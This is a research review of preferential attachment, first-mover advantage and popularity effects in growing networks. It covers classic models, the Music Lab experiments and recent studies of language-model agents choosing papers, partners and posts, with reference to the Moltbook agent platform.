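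2. A single new follow therefore goes to an agent with k followers with probability (k + a)/(t(m + a)).
3. The next newcomer makes m follows, so that agent's expected gain is m(k + a)/(t(m + a)).
4. If the population grows by 1%, then, k + a grows by m/(m + a) per cent. An agent that arrived at time s started with no followers, so k + a started at a.

Adding up this growth from s to t gives

k = a[(t/s)^(m/(m + a)) − 1]

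With m = a = 5, the exponent is one half, so k + a doubles whenever the population quadruples. The table shows the expected number of followers once 10,000 agents have joined. The last column assumes that newcomers choose completely at random, which makes the formula m × ln(t/s).

| Arrival | Followers, Price's model | Followers, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 153 | 35 |
| Step 100 | 45 | 23 |
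| Step 1,000 | 11 | 12 |
| Step 5,000 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Step 9,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Early agents gain more followers even under random choice, because more newcomers have had the chance to pick them. Preferential attachment widens this gap. It roughly doubles the followers of the agent that arrives at step 100, while every agent that arrives after about step 800 (92% of all agents) gets fewer followers than it would under random choice. The first tenth of arrivals end up with 53% of all follows, compared with 33% under random choice.

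These are averages, and individual results vary by chance. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) derives the whole distribution for each arrival time. For the agent from step 100, the mean is 45 followers and the standard deviation is about 21, so two identical agents that arrive together could easily finish with 25 and 65. But luck rarely makes up for arriving late. Of the agents that arrive around step 5,000, only about one in 700 would have ten or more followers.

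Under preferential attachment, early agents keep their lead in followers, but their share of all follows shrinks as the population grows. When the population grows from 10,000 to 40,000, the expected follower count of the agent that joined at step 100 rises from 45 to 95. The total number of follows quadruples, so that agent's share falls from 0.09% to just under 0.05%. The falling PageRank share of Moltbook's top agents is therefore not evidence against preferential attachment.

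### How unequal the result is

The same formula gives the shape of the distribution. Ignoring luck, an agent has more than k followers if it arrived early enough, which means before step

s = t(1 + k/a)^(−(m + a)/m)

Dividing by t gives the fraction of agents with more than k followers, (1 + k/a)^(−(1 + a/m)). The fraction with exactly k followers falls one power of k faster, so for large k it follows a power law, k^(−(2 + a/m)), with the same exponent as Newman's exact solution. When m = a, the exponent is 3, so agents with 200 followers are about an eighth as common as agents with 100.

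A lower exponent means more concentration. In a pure power law with exponent α, the top fraction P of agents holds a share of

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The top 1% hold 10% of all links when the exponent is 3 and 66% when it is 2.1. Price's model produces an exponent of 2.1 when a is a tenth of m, which means that newcomers make only about one in eleven of their follows at random.

The model is somewhat more unequal than a pure power law, in which even the lowest-ranked agent has a fair number of links. With m = a = 5, 29% of agents have no followers and the median agent has two. The top 1% hold about 21% of follows, and the Gini coefficient is 0.72. If newcomers choose at random, the top 1% still hold 6% and the Gini coefficient is 0.55, because some agents have been around longer.

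Barabási and Albert tested the effects of growth and of the preference for well-connected points separately. When new points joined but linked at random, highly connected points became exponentially rare. When links still favored well-connected points but no new points joined, the distribution of links never settled, and eventually every point was connected to every other.

### Copying

Influence can become concentrated even if agents can't see follower counts. Suppose a newcomer picks an agent at random. Half the time it follows that agent, and half the time it follows someone that agent follows. The second route can reach an agent through any of its followers, so there are a hundred times as many ways to reach an agent with a hundred followers as an agent with one. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes this as a fast way to simulate preferential attachment. If every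 agent follows m others, the result is Price's model with a = m.

An agent does roughly this when it reads a random account's posts and then follows someone mentioned there, even if it knows nothing about who is popular. Late arrivals do just as badly as in Price's model, because few agents follow them and so few newcomers find them.

### Do early arrivals really win?

Newman compared the model with 2,407 papers on network theory. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations, the second tenth 26 and the latest tenth 0.08. The model predicted this effect of arrival time well, using two constants that Newman had fitted to the overall distribution of citations.

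The way Newman chose the papers makes this result more likely, because the data set consists of five well-cited early papers, which had to rank high, and the papers that cite them. But those five can't explain the whole result. The most cited paper had 2,623 citations, so the five had at most 13,115 in total. Without them, the rest of the first tenth would still average at least 48 citations each, nearly twice the second tenth's figure.

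Simon's version of the model gives the first arrival an even larger advantage. In it, each new item founds a new group with probability ρ and otherwise joins an existing group, chosen in proportion to size. According to *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016), the first group ends up about 1/ρ times as large as the pattern among the later groups would suggest. The paper tests this by comparing Barabási and Albert's article with 692 later papers that have "scale-free networks" in the title. Barabási and Albert's article had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the later papers implied, close to the model's prediction of about 9.5. But this is only one article, and an article that launches a field might be cited that much on its merits.

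Other data show no such advantage. Newman found no first-mover effect among papers on adult neural stem cells, perhaps because they belonged to an older and larger field. Adamic and Huberman found no relationship between a website's age and its number of links. Even in network theory, more late papers became highly cited than the model predicts.

### Fitness

In reality some agents are better at attracting links than others. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, gave each point in the network a fixed fitness η and made the chance of a new link proportional to η × k instead of k. Here k counts links in both directions, so each newcomer starts with the m links it makes itself. Its expected number of links is then

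k = m(t/s)^(η/C)

where C depends on how fitness varies across the population. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally common, C is about 1.255.

A late arrival can now overtake an earlier one if its fitness is higher. Suppose each newcomer makes five links, agent A arrives at step 100 with a fitness of 0.5, and agent B arrives at step 1,000 with a fitness of 1. An observer who looked at step 5,000 would see A ahead. At step 10,000 the two are level, with about 31 links each, and by step 100,000 B has 196 and A has 78.

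Whether the leading agent keeps its share of links depends on how fitness is distributed among agents. Bianconi and Barabási's *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* describes three possible outcomes. If all agents are equally fit, the oldest lead. If fitness varies moderately, the fittest lead, but their share of all links shrinks towards zero as the network grows. If very high fitness is rare enough, the fittest agent keeps a fixed share of links however many others join.

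In the model, fitness is just a number and doesn't imply a goal. In practice, it could reflect good writing, a popular subject or an owner who advertises the agent elsewhere, but it could equally reflect the agent's deliberate efforts to win followers. Researchers usually estimate fitness from how fast a point gained links, so a high value means only that an agent grew quickly for its size, whatever the reason.

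### Unequal activity

An even simpler explanation is that some agents are more active. Suppose every post brings its author one new follower on average, regardless of the author's popularity or the post's quality. An agent whose owner has set it to post 50 times a day then gains about 50 followers a day, while one that posts once a day gains about one.

An agent that joins late but posts as often as an early one gains as many followers each week, though its total stays lower. Under preferential attachment, it would be behind on both measures. Dividing follower counts by the number of posts would remove the difference between agents.

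Price and colleagues found that votes on Moltbook were distributed far more unequally among agents than posts were. Differences in how much agents post can't fully explain this, because votes would have been roughly as unequal as posts if each post had earned about the same number of votes.

### Random proportional growth

Luck can also produce large differences if it multiplies what an agent already has. Suppose 1,024 agents each start with ten followers, and each week every agent has a 50% chance of doubling its followers and otherwise keeps the same number. After ten weeks, the typical agent has 320 followers. On average, one agent has doubled every week and has 10,240, and one has never doubled and still has ten. The top 1% hold roughly 10% of all followers, even though every agent had the same chance of growing.

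Late arrivals are more likely to get ahead of early agents here than in Price's model, because a single good week can double even a very large following. In Price's model, followers arrive one at a time, so an agent's luck largely averages out once it has many followers. Here, an agent that starts three weeks late, also with ten followers, has about a one in six chance of being ahead of a given early agent at the end of week ten.

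Multiplying many random factors produces a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the follower count follows a bell curve. On a chart it can look much like a power law, so inferring the mechanism from the shape is risky. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) describes a large network of physics citations in which papers gained citations at a rate almost proportional to the number they already had. This is close to preferential attachment, yet the resulting distribution was log-normal.

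*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that researchers often take a power law as evidence of preferential attachment. This inference is risky because fitness can also produce a power law. To find the mechanism, researchers need to know which agents gained links, when they gained them, and how many links every agent had at the time.

### When one agent takes nearly all

In Price's model, an agent with twice as many followers attracts new ones about twice as fast. Suppose agent A has 20 followers and agent B has 10. If newcomers choose in proportion to follower count, they choose A twice as often. Both agents then grow by the same percentage, and A tends to stay at twice B's size. If the advantage is larger, with newcomers choosing in proportion to the square of the follower count, they choose A four times as often. A then grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and the ratio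 of A's followers to B's keeps rising.

Suppose an agent's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to k^γ, where k is the number of links it already has. If γ is below 1, agents with many links grow more slowly in percentage terms than those with few, and links are spread less unequally than under a power law. If γ is above 1, *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* shows that a single node ends up linked to almost every other. *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (2023) shows that this happens even when γ is between 1 and 2.

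When γ is above 2, the first agent may get every link. If each newcomer makes one link and the first agent has received all N so far, *Organization of Growing Random Networks* gives the chance that it also gets the next one as 1/(1 + N^(1 − γ)). For γ = 3, this is 50% for N = 1, 80% for N = 2 and 90% for N = 3. Multiplying the chances for every N from 1 up gives about 27%, so in more than a quarter of such networks no other agent would ever receive a link.

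If each newcomer follows five different agents, no agent can hold more than a fifth of all follows, but nearly everyone can still follow the winner. An agent that arrives after the winner has taken a large lead has almost no chance of catching up. This concentration may not be obvious at first, because such a network can look like an ordinary power law while it is still small, as the title of *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (2008) indicates.

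### A feed sorted by popularity

A feed can give a popular post a bigger advantage than its vote count justifies. Suppose one post has 11 votes and another has 10. If new votes were split in proportion to existing ones, the leader would get 52% of them. But if the feed puts the leader on top and three times as many readers open the top post as the next one, the leader gets 75%, assuming readers like both equally.

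It is understandable that platforms rank posts by popularity, because good posts should become popular early and then be easier to find, as *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains. But votes also depend on what the feed has already shown people.

How easily late arrivals gain influence depends on how the feed sorts posts. If it ranks them by total votes, a new post starts at the bottom, where hardly anyone sees it, but if it favours recent posts, a newcomer's post can reach the top on its first day. Even then, established agents may have more followers to give their posts the first few votes.

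Those first votes can affect later ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments on a Reddit-like site. They randomly chose some comments to start with an extra upvote, and later readers were more likely to upvote those than untouched ones. An initial downvote had no lasting effect on the overall score, because it drew extra upvotes as well as downvotes.

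### Music Lab

Preferential attachment implies that if history started again, different agents might become the most influential. Nobody can rerun Moltbook, but *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a way to rerun a market for songs. The Music Lab website offered 48 songs by unknown bands. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to the songs, rate them and download them.

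The researchers randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, or "worlds", had about 700 participants each, who also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, the same kind of listeners and zero downloads at the start, and each developed separately. Downloads in the group without counts showed how appealing each song was on its own.

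In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the detailed results:

| | Random order with counts | Sorted by downloads with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
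| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, range over eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

Without counts, the Gini coefficient in the second experiment was only 0.19. Participants were randomly assigned to see the counts or not, so the counts and the sorting must have caused the extra inequality, even though songs cannot seek an audience.

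The winners also differed between worlds. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads varied more between two worlds that showed download counts than between two random halves of the group that saw no counts. Quality still mattered, since songs' average ranks across the eight worlds correlated at 0.93 between the two experiments. This is the classic demonstration that winning depends on both history and quality. Someone who saw only one world could easily have credited its top song with qualities that other songs shared.

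The evidence that sorting adds to inequality is a little weaker than the evidence on counts. Salganik and colleagues ran the two experiments one after the other, with different page layouts and different participants (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second). But all eight sorted worlds were more unequal than any of the unsorted ones. A third experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants also used sorted lists and produced similar inequality, so the change in participants is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two experiments.

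False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, most songs then moved towards their false positions.

Popularity seems to affect mainly what people try. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and separated the decision to listen from the decision to download. Download counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Consistent with this, participants in the third experiment listened to about twice as many songs as those in the second, and success seemed more predictable, probably because good songs were less likely to go unheard. If language-model agents behave like these listeners,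 a platform could reduce the advantage of early arrivals by showing each new agent's posts to a random sample of readers.

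## Do language-model agents favour what is already popular?

Language-model agents tend to pick what other agents have already picked. The clearest evidence comes from a version of the Music Lab experiment that used research papers instead of songs. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent chose which papers it would read in full, with no limit on the number. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had no memory of earlier choices.

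The agents belonged to ten separate communities of 100 and chose one after another. In five communities they saw only the papers. In the other five they also saw how many earlier agents in their community had selected each paper. All counts started at zero, and the papers appeared in a new random order each time.

| Average per community | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers selected by each agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
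| Papers selected at least once | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers that received 80% of selections | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient of selections | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Difference between two communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

The last row is the share of selections that would have to move to other papers to make two communities match.

Chupilkin's agents made very unequal selections even without seeing counts. They were copies of one model, and all 1,000 selected the same favourite paper. Music Lab's second experiment, whose listeners were different people with different tastes, had a Gini coefficient of only 0.19 without counts. The agents' preferences also differed from those of human readers. Without counts, the number of times agents selected a paper had a rank correlation of 0.288 with its citations and 0.044 with its downloads.

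The counts changed the ranking of the papers very little. The rank correlation between total selections with and without counts was 0.953, so the counts mostly drew more selections to papers the model already tended to choose. This figure slightly overstates how alike individual communities were, because each total combines five communities, and a paper's good luck in one can partly cancel its bad luck in another.

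### Following the crowd or being choosier

The higher Gini coefficient doesn't prove that agents followed one another, because agents who saw counts also chose fewer papers. An agent can select a paper only once, so the coefficient is highest when all agents choose the same list. For lists of 17.29 papers that maximum is 1 − 17.29/114, or 0.848, and for lists of 14.32 papers it is 0.874. If the agents who saw counts had just left out the papers they liked least, the coefficient would have risen without any imitation.

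Chupilkin tried to rule out an effect of list length by deleting selections at random until every community had 1,404. The coefficients stayed at 0.754 and 0.844. But random deletion removes favourites and marginal papers at the same rate, whereas a choosier agent would drop the marginal ones, so the check doesn't rule out an effect of list length. Part of the difference between communities did come from the number of selections, since the gap shrank from 7.3% against 10.6% to 8.7% against 10.7%.

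The order in which agents selected papers gives better evidence of imitation. Chupilkin compared each paper's selection rate among the first ten agents with its rate among the remaining 90, adjusting for the paper's overall popularity and how selective each community was. When agents could see counts, a ten-percentage-point lead among the first ten was associated with a lead of about three points among the rest. When they couldn't, the later lead was only 0.2 points.

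### A head start assigned at random

In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave some papers a false head start. The experiment used 20 papers, drawn at random from the 23 that between 10% and 70% of agents had chosen without seeing counts. Chupilkin set up twenty new communities of ten agents each and arranged them in pairs. In one community of each pair, ten of the papers started with five selections and the other ten with none. In the other community the starting counts were reversed, so each paper could be compared with and without the head start.

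Agents selected a paper 60% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% of the time when it did not. The average agent therefore chose six of the ten boosted papers and one or two of the others. The gap was 43.4 percentage points for the first five agents and 47.7 for the last five, so the effect did not fade within the ten choices.

Because the head starts were random, this is strong evidence that visible popularity changes what these agents choose. The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to an ordinary platform, though. The first agent in each community saw a 5 beside ten papers and a 0 beside the other 104, including the paper that every agent had chosen in the first experiment. The counts looked as if five earlier agents had all chosen the same ten papers. On a real platform the favourites would have high counts too, so a lead of five would stand out less.

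The model also had no strong preference for or against the papers tested. A head start could hardly help a paper that every agent selects anyway, and Chupilkin did not test whether it could help one that almost no agent selects. The 45.55-point difference may include a loss for the papers without a head start, since agents may have left them out after filling their lists with boosted papers.

The two experiments are consistent with each other. When all counts start at zero, the first agents mostly choose the options the model already favours, so the counts reinforce a ranking that would have emerged anyway. When the first counts are arbitrary, later agents reinforce those instead. On a platform where most agents run on similar models, an agent whose posts suit those models would benefit first. A few early votes from its owner's other accounts could make the most difference to posts of middling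 appeal.

### When popularity is the only clue

In earlier experiments with older models, agents chose other agents rather than papers. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, each newcomer to a network saw a random sample of 10 or 50 existing members and had to link to a fixed number of them. In the simplest version, the newcomer saw only each member's number of connections and a meaningless name, such as "fefg". The networks grew from 4 members to 1,500, and each simulation ran 30 times.

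The models favoured well-connected members even more strongly than preferential attachment predicts. If a newcomer can make one link and sees members with 7, 6, 4 and 2 connections, preferential attachment gives it a 7/19 (37%) chance of choosing the first. The networks built by Gemini 1.5 Flash looked much more like those in which newcomers always choose the members with the most connections. GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout behaved similarly.

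Mehdizadeh and Hilbert point out that the models may have relied on the number of connections because it was the only information they had. A model choosing between "fefg" and "terq" has no other reason to prefer either, so the result need not mean that the models value popularity.

Showing newcomers only a sample of members also limits how many links one member can gain. By a rough calculation, a member that led from the start and gained a link from every newcomer that saw it would end up with about 220 links in a network of 1,500, because most newcomers would never see it. If every newcomer saw the whole list, that member would be linked to everyone.

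*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024), a preprint published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, had language models join a network that grew to 200 members. Each newcomer could link to anyone already in it. When the models saw only how many links each member had, they built star-like networks, with nearly all links going to a few central members. When they saw a list of each member's contacts instead, the networks still had hubs, but the links were spread more widely. Popularity therefore had less effect when the models had to work it out from lists than when they saw it as a number.

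GPT-3.5 had a weaker preference for hubs than newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5's preference grew stronger at lower temperatures, which make a model's output less random. These models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly current agents favour popular accounts.

### Popularity against similarity

Language models favour popular members of a network less when they have other information about them. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added one social trait to each member's description, such as age or political orientation, the models no longer simply chose the best-connected members. They often preferred members who shared the newcomer's trait, especially political orientation. For most traits, GPT-4o Mini's choices split members almost completely into groups that shared the trait.

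Members labelled as men linked to women more often than women linked to men, and members without a degree linked to graduates more often than the reverse, so women and graduates had more links on average. In the fitness model's terms, a label the researchers assigned raised a member's fitness, although no member did anything to attract links.

Papachristou and Yuan measured the balance between popularity and similarity in real networks. They removed one of a person's contacts from the data and asked a model, acting as that person, to choose a new contact from 15 candidates, or from 5 in two of the networks. One candidate was the removed contact. The model saw each candidate's profile and existing contacts. The researchers then estimated how its choices depended on three things:

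chance of choosing *j* ∝ d(j)^α × w(j)^β × c(j)^γ

Here d(j) is the candidate's number of links, w(j) is the number of traits it shares with the person choosing, and c(j) is the number of contacts they have in common. With α = 1 and β = γ = 0, this is plain preferential attachment. GPT-4o Mini gave these results:

| Network | Popularity (α) | Shared traits (β) | Common contacts (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
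| Students at Caltech on Facebook | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | 0.54 | 3.47 | −0.09 |
| Employees of one company | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |

If two Caltech students were otherwise equal and one had twice as many friends, the model was only about 1.3 times as likely to choose the more popular one. In the company, it was about 2.6 times as likely. The company's negative value for shared traits probably reflects subordinates choosing managers, which the paper compares to people looking for a better career.

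The exponent for popularity was below 0.5 for all five models in all three Facebook networks. In the previous section's models of growth, an exponent below 1 leads to less inequality than preferential attachment. The same kind of agent can build a star when it sees only link counts, and a network with much more evenly spread links when it also sees who the candidates are. However, the exponents come from single choices in existing networks, and Papachristou and Yuan did not grow those networks for long enough to see whether hubs would form.

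### Likes and reshares in a simulated feed

Most agents on a social platform see a post's popularity as a number beside it. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated a day on a platform modelled on the Chinese site Weibo. The 558 agents ran on a small model, Qwen-8B, and had profiles and follow links taken from real users. The simulation started with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. Each active agent saw a feed of posts with their like and reshare counts, and could read, like, repost or quote each one.

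Posts that already had more likes and reshares were far more likely to get a response. Each step up on the study's logarithmic popularity scale multiplied the odds of a response by about 102, which would raise the probability from about 6% to 86% in the smallest feed.

This large effect does not show that agents responded to the counts. The paper's subtitle lists popularity cues among its controlled tests, but Peng and colleagues let the counts develop during the simulation instead of assigning them. Suppose agents ignore the counts, and 10% of them like post A while 50% like post B. After 20 agents have seen both, A has about two likes and B about ten, and the next agent is still more likely to like B. The regression did not adjust for differences in appeal between posts, so B's advantage would appear to be an effect of its likes. Chupilkin avoided this problem by assigning the head start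 at random.

Peng and colleagues did control the size of the feed and a sentence in the instructions about what users typically do. With 33 posts in the feed instead of 7, the odds that an agent responded to a given post fell by almost three quarters. The sentence had an even clearer effect on the kind of response. Reposts made up less than 2% of responses without it, but 62% to 83%, depending on the size of the feed, when it described reposting as typical.

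A platform can therefore change which accounts look influential by changing its instructions to agents. If it describes following as normal, follower counts may rise across the site even though no agent has become more persuasive or more eager for an audience. Moltbook changed its instructions on following and upvoting within weeks of its launch, so some of the growth in followers and karma there may come from those changes.

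The feed's ranking rule matters too. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a simple platform where language-model agents could post, repost and follow one another, and a small elite came to dominate attention. They then tried six changes, including a chronological feed and hidden follower counts. Most brought modest improvements at best. The chronological feed did the most to even out attention, but it also amplified extreme posts. Agents can thus produce a concentrated network because of what the feed shows them, even if they give little weight to the counts.

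### Model names, roles and sales pitches

In Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, agents chose partners for answering questions or debating. They did not see how popular a partner was. The network began with two agents of each of two types, such as a stronger and a weaker model, and developed over 100 steps:

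1. A program decides whether to add a new agent, which happens in half of the steps, and proposes three pairs of agents.
2. In each pair, one agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to communicate with it.
3. The other agent reads this pitch along with the sender's role, model name and piece of evidence. It then accepts or refuses and decides how much text, how many rounds and how much reasoning effort to grant.
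4. The program rescales these amounts so that every step adds the same total to the network.

Arrows here run in the direction information travels. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured influence as the communication an agent sends divided by the communication it receives. This ratio ignores volume, so an agent that sends two units and receives one scores 2, while an agent that sends 50 and receives 50 scores 1.

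Stronger models usually had more influence. GPT-4.1 had more than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a large Llama model more than a small one. Commercial models also generally outranked freely downloadable ones. This may be because stronger models write better pitches, but the receiving agent could also read the sender's model name and may have favoured names it associated with quality. Swapping the names while keeping the pitches the same would distinguish between these explanations.

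An agent's role could matter more than the strength of its model. In one experiment, researchers told some agents to act as explainers and others as verifiers, who check answers. The explainers became more influential when all agents ran on the same model, and usually even when the verifiers ran on a stronger one. Proponents also outranked opponents in debates. The researchers call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barrier that keeps qualified people out of top jobs.

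The instructions probably contributed, because they told the receiving agent to choose whoever seemed more reliable and to consider how persuasive and confident the pitch was. An explainer can confidently offer an answer, but a verifier can only offer to check someone else's. The explainers' position therefore came from a role that a person had written and a rule that rewarded confident pitches. The protocol also required every agent to pitch itself, so the experiment can't show whether agents would seek influence if left alone.

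### How much of the effect is built in

Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe their networks as showing preferential attachment, but part of it comes from the program that proposes the pairs. It draws a type first, and a type that has already sent or received more communication has a higher chance of being drawn. For senders, the chance of drawing type R is

π(R) = (D(R) + 1.5 × N(R)) / (D + 1.5 × N)

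where D(R) is all the communication that type R has sent so far, N(R) is its number of agents, and D and N are the totals for both types. After 100 steps D is 300, because each step adds one unit of text, one of rounds and one of reasoning effort, and there are about 54 agents. If half of the agents belong to type R and have sent two thirds of the communication, the program draws type R 63% of the time. Its agents get more chances to send their pitches, whatever the other agents think of them.

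This rule can't create a lasting gap by itself. If agents accepted both types equally, new agents would keep joining both and the shares would drift back towards one half. But the rule amplifies any preference the agents already have. Suppose they accept type R slightly more often, so that it would send 54% of all communication if the program drew both types equally often. By a rough calculation with the study's default settings, the sampling rule raises this share to about 60% in the long run, which widens the gap between the types from 8 percentage points to about 20.

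Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the protocol favours prominent types, and justify it by arguing that real agents can see only part of a network. This is reasonable, since feeds do show prominent accounts more often, but it means the final gap reflects both the agents' choices and the protocol's bias. Running the same protocol with equal chances for both types would show how much the agents contribute.

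The program draws every agent of a given type with the same probability, so an agent gets no extra proposals for being well connected. The networks still had a few agents with many links. Some of this concentration would occur even if agents accepted proposals at random, because agents that arrived early have had more chances to form links.

### Errors from the centre

A central agent's mistake can do more damage than a peripheral agent's. To study this, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let a network form, froze its links and ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. In every round, each agent received information from all the agents with a link pointing to it. The researchers then counted the agents that gave a correct answer and those that repeated a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

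When the prominent agents were also the more reliable ones, correct answers became more common from round to round and hallucinations became rarer. The opposite happened when prominence and reliability did not match. Hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network than those from peripheral agents, which often did not spread.

The experiment supports the idea that position matters, but gives less clear support to the idea that weak models at the centre cause errors to spread. According to the caption of the results chart, every agent in this part ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so none was a weaker model. The caption and the main text also give different descriptions of the chart. In the caption, the two panels show a reliable network and an unreliable one, but in the main text they show the spread of errors and the spread of correct evidence.

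The researchers also tried to reduce the damage by giving less weight to messages from the favoured type to the other, for example from explainers to verifiers. This modestly improved accuracy where the favoured agents were less reliable, and lowered it where they were more reliable. The change penalises every message from one type to the other equally, however prominent the sender, although the researchers describe it as weakening preferential attachment. The results still show that limiting the reach of central agents helps only if they are worse sources than the agents that would replace them.

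### Do visible scores create a hierarchy?

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents drew pictures together. The agents used Auber's Poietic Generator, which dates from 1986 and gives each participant one square of a shared canvas. Everyone sees the whole canvas, and no one has a goal or a special position. Each agent controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels.

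Twenty-five agents produced elaborate but largely unrelated drawings when there were no limits on their descriptions of the canvas. When Auber restricted the length of the descriptions, the drawings began to converge and some agents attracted more attention than others. In the fourth and final phase, the agents also predicted how the canvas would develop and could see how accurate each other's predictions were. They then gave the best predictors more attention and imitated them.

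Auber, who calls the work preliminary, concludes that the visible scores reinforced a hierarchy that had already begun to form. The first differences appeared before any scores were visible, but in a small group some agents will attract more attention than others by chance. The last phase also introduced prediction, a visible ranking and a preference for imitating certain agents together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ranking. Repeating that phase with the scores calculated but hidden would test this effect directly.

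A session with people at the Centre Pompidou in Paris shows that a participant can become central without any score. One man left his square black and did nothing more. The other participants soon rearranged their drawings around it, and he learned that he was the centre of attention only when someone told him.

### Numbers, names and content

The experiments disagree about the strength of the pull towards popularity largely because agents saw different things.

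| Experiment | Information on popularity | Other information | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin, first | Earlier selections or none | Titles and abstracts | Whether agents saw counts |
| Chupilkin, second | Earlier selections | Titles and abstracts | Starting counts, at random |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Number of links | Meaningless names, sometimes one trait | Traits and sample size |
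| Papachristou and Yuan, artificial networks | Number of links or lists of contacts | None | Form of the information |
| Papachristou and Yuan, real networks | Lists of contacts | Profiles | Network and model |
| Peng and colleagues | Likes and reshares | Posts | Feed size and stated norms |
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | None | Role, model name, evidence and pitch | Models and roles |
| Auber, last phase | Ranking of predictors | Shared canvas | Several things at once |

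Popularity affected agents' choices most when the options differed only in a number showing how popular they were. When agents also had profiles or abstracts, they used those too, and the number mattered most for options of middling appeal. Agents on Moltbook can read the posts themselves, which should weaken the effect of votes, but ranking the feed by votes can still determine which posts they read.

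None of these experiments tested whether agents favour a familiar account. Chupilkin's agents saw no author names, and the names in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study were random letters. An agent on Moltbook can see the same username every day and store a memory of it, so an established account might keep its audience because agents recognise it, even if the site hid every count. Researchers could test this by showing agents the same post under a well-known name and an unknown one.

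## Which null model should an agent's rise be compared with?

Forty followers can be ordinary for one agent and unusual for another. A researcher needs a null model to tell which, and the choice of model matters because the researcher can't use it to test anything it holds fixed.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | Every agent's number of links | Whether links cluster or run both ways more than chance would produce |
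| Growth | Arrival order and the general rule for gaining links | Whether an agent has too many followers for its age |
| Activity | The number and timing of each agent's posts | Whether an agent's posts do better than other agents' |
| Feed | Which posts the site showed, and where | Whether readers respond more than a post's position explains |
| Fitness | Each agent's own power to attract links | Whether an agent's growth has changed |

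An agent's rise is best compared with the growth null first, because follower counts depend heavily on when an agent arrived. Comparisons with the activity, feed and fitness nulls can then rule out other explanations.

### Rewiring keeps every follower count

Network researchers often use degree-preserving rewiring. A program picks two links at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A now links to D and C to B. After many swaps the links are random, but every agent has the same in-degree and out-degree as before.

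Hou and Ji did this with Moltbook's reply network of 2 February, which had 17,417 agents and 161,320 arrows. They measured each property in the real network and in many rewired ones, then calculated

z = (real value − average of rewired values) / standard deviation of rewired values

Clustering, the tendency of two agents linked to a third to be linked to each other, was well above the rewired level. Busy agents were also linked to quiet ones more often than their link counts alone would produce, and the network split more sharply into communities. But the share of agents in the largest connected group was about the same as in the rewired networks, so agents' link counts are enough to explain it.

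The excess clustering may simply come from agents talking in threads. If A and B both comment on C's post and then answer each other, the three form a triangle, which rewiring breaks up.

Hou and Ji also counted the patterns of links among groups of three agents, with a puzzling result. They found more groups without any links than in the rewired networks, and fewer of nearly every connected kind. But rewiring doesn't change the number of links, and every link belongs to the same number of groups. If more groups are empty, the others must contain more links on average, so at least one of the denser kinds should be more common. The sampling may explain this, because they counted these groups among only 5,000 randomly chosen agents. If that sample missed a few hubs and the rewired networks didn't, almost every connected pattern would look rare.

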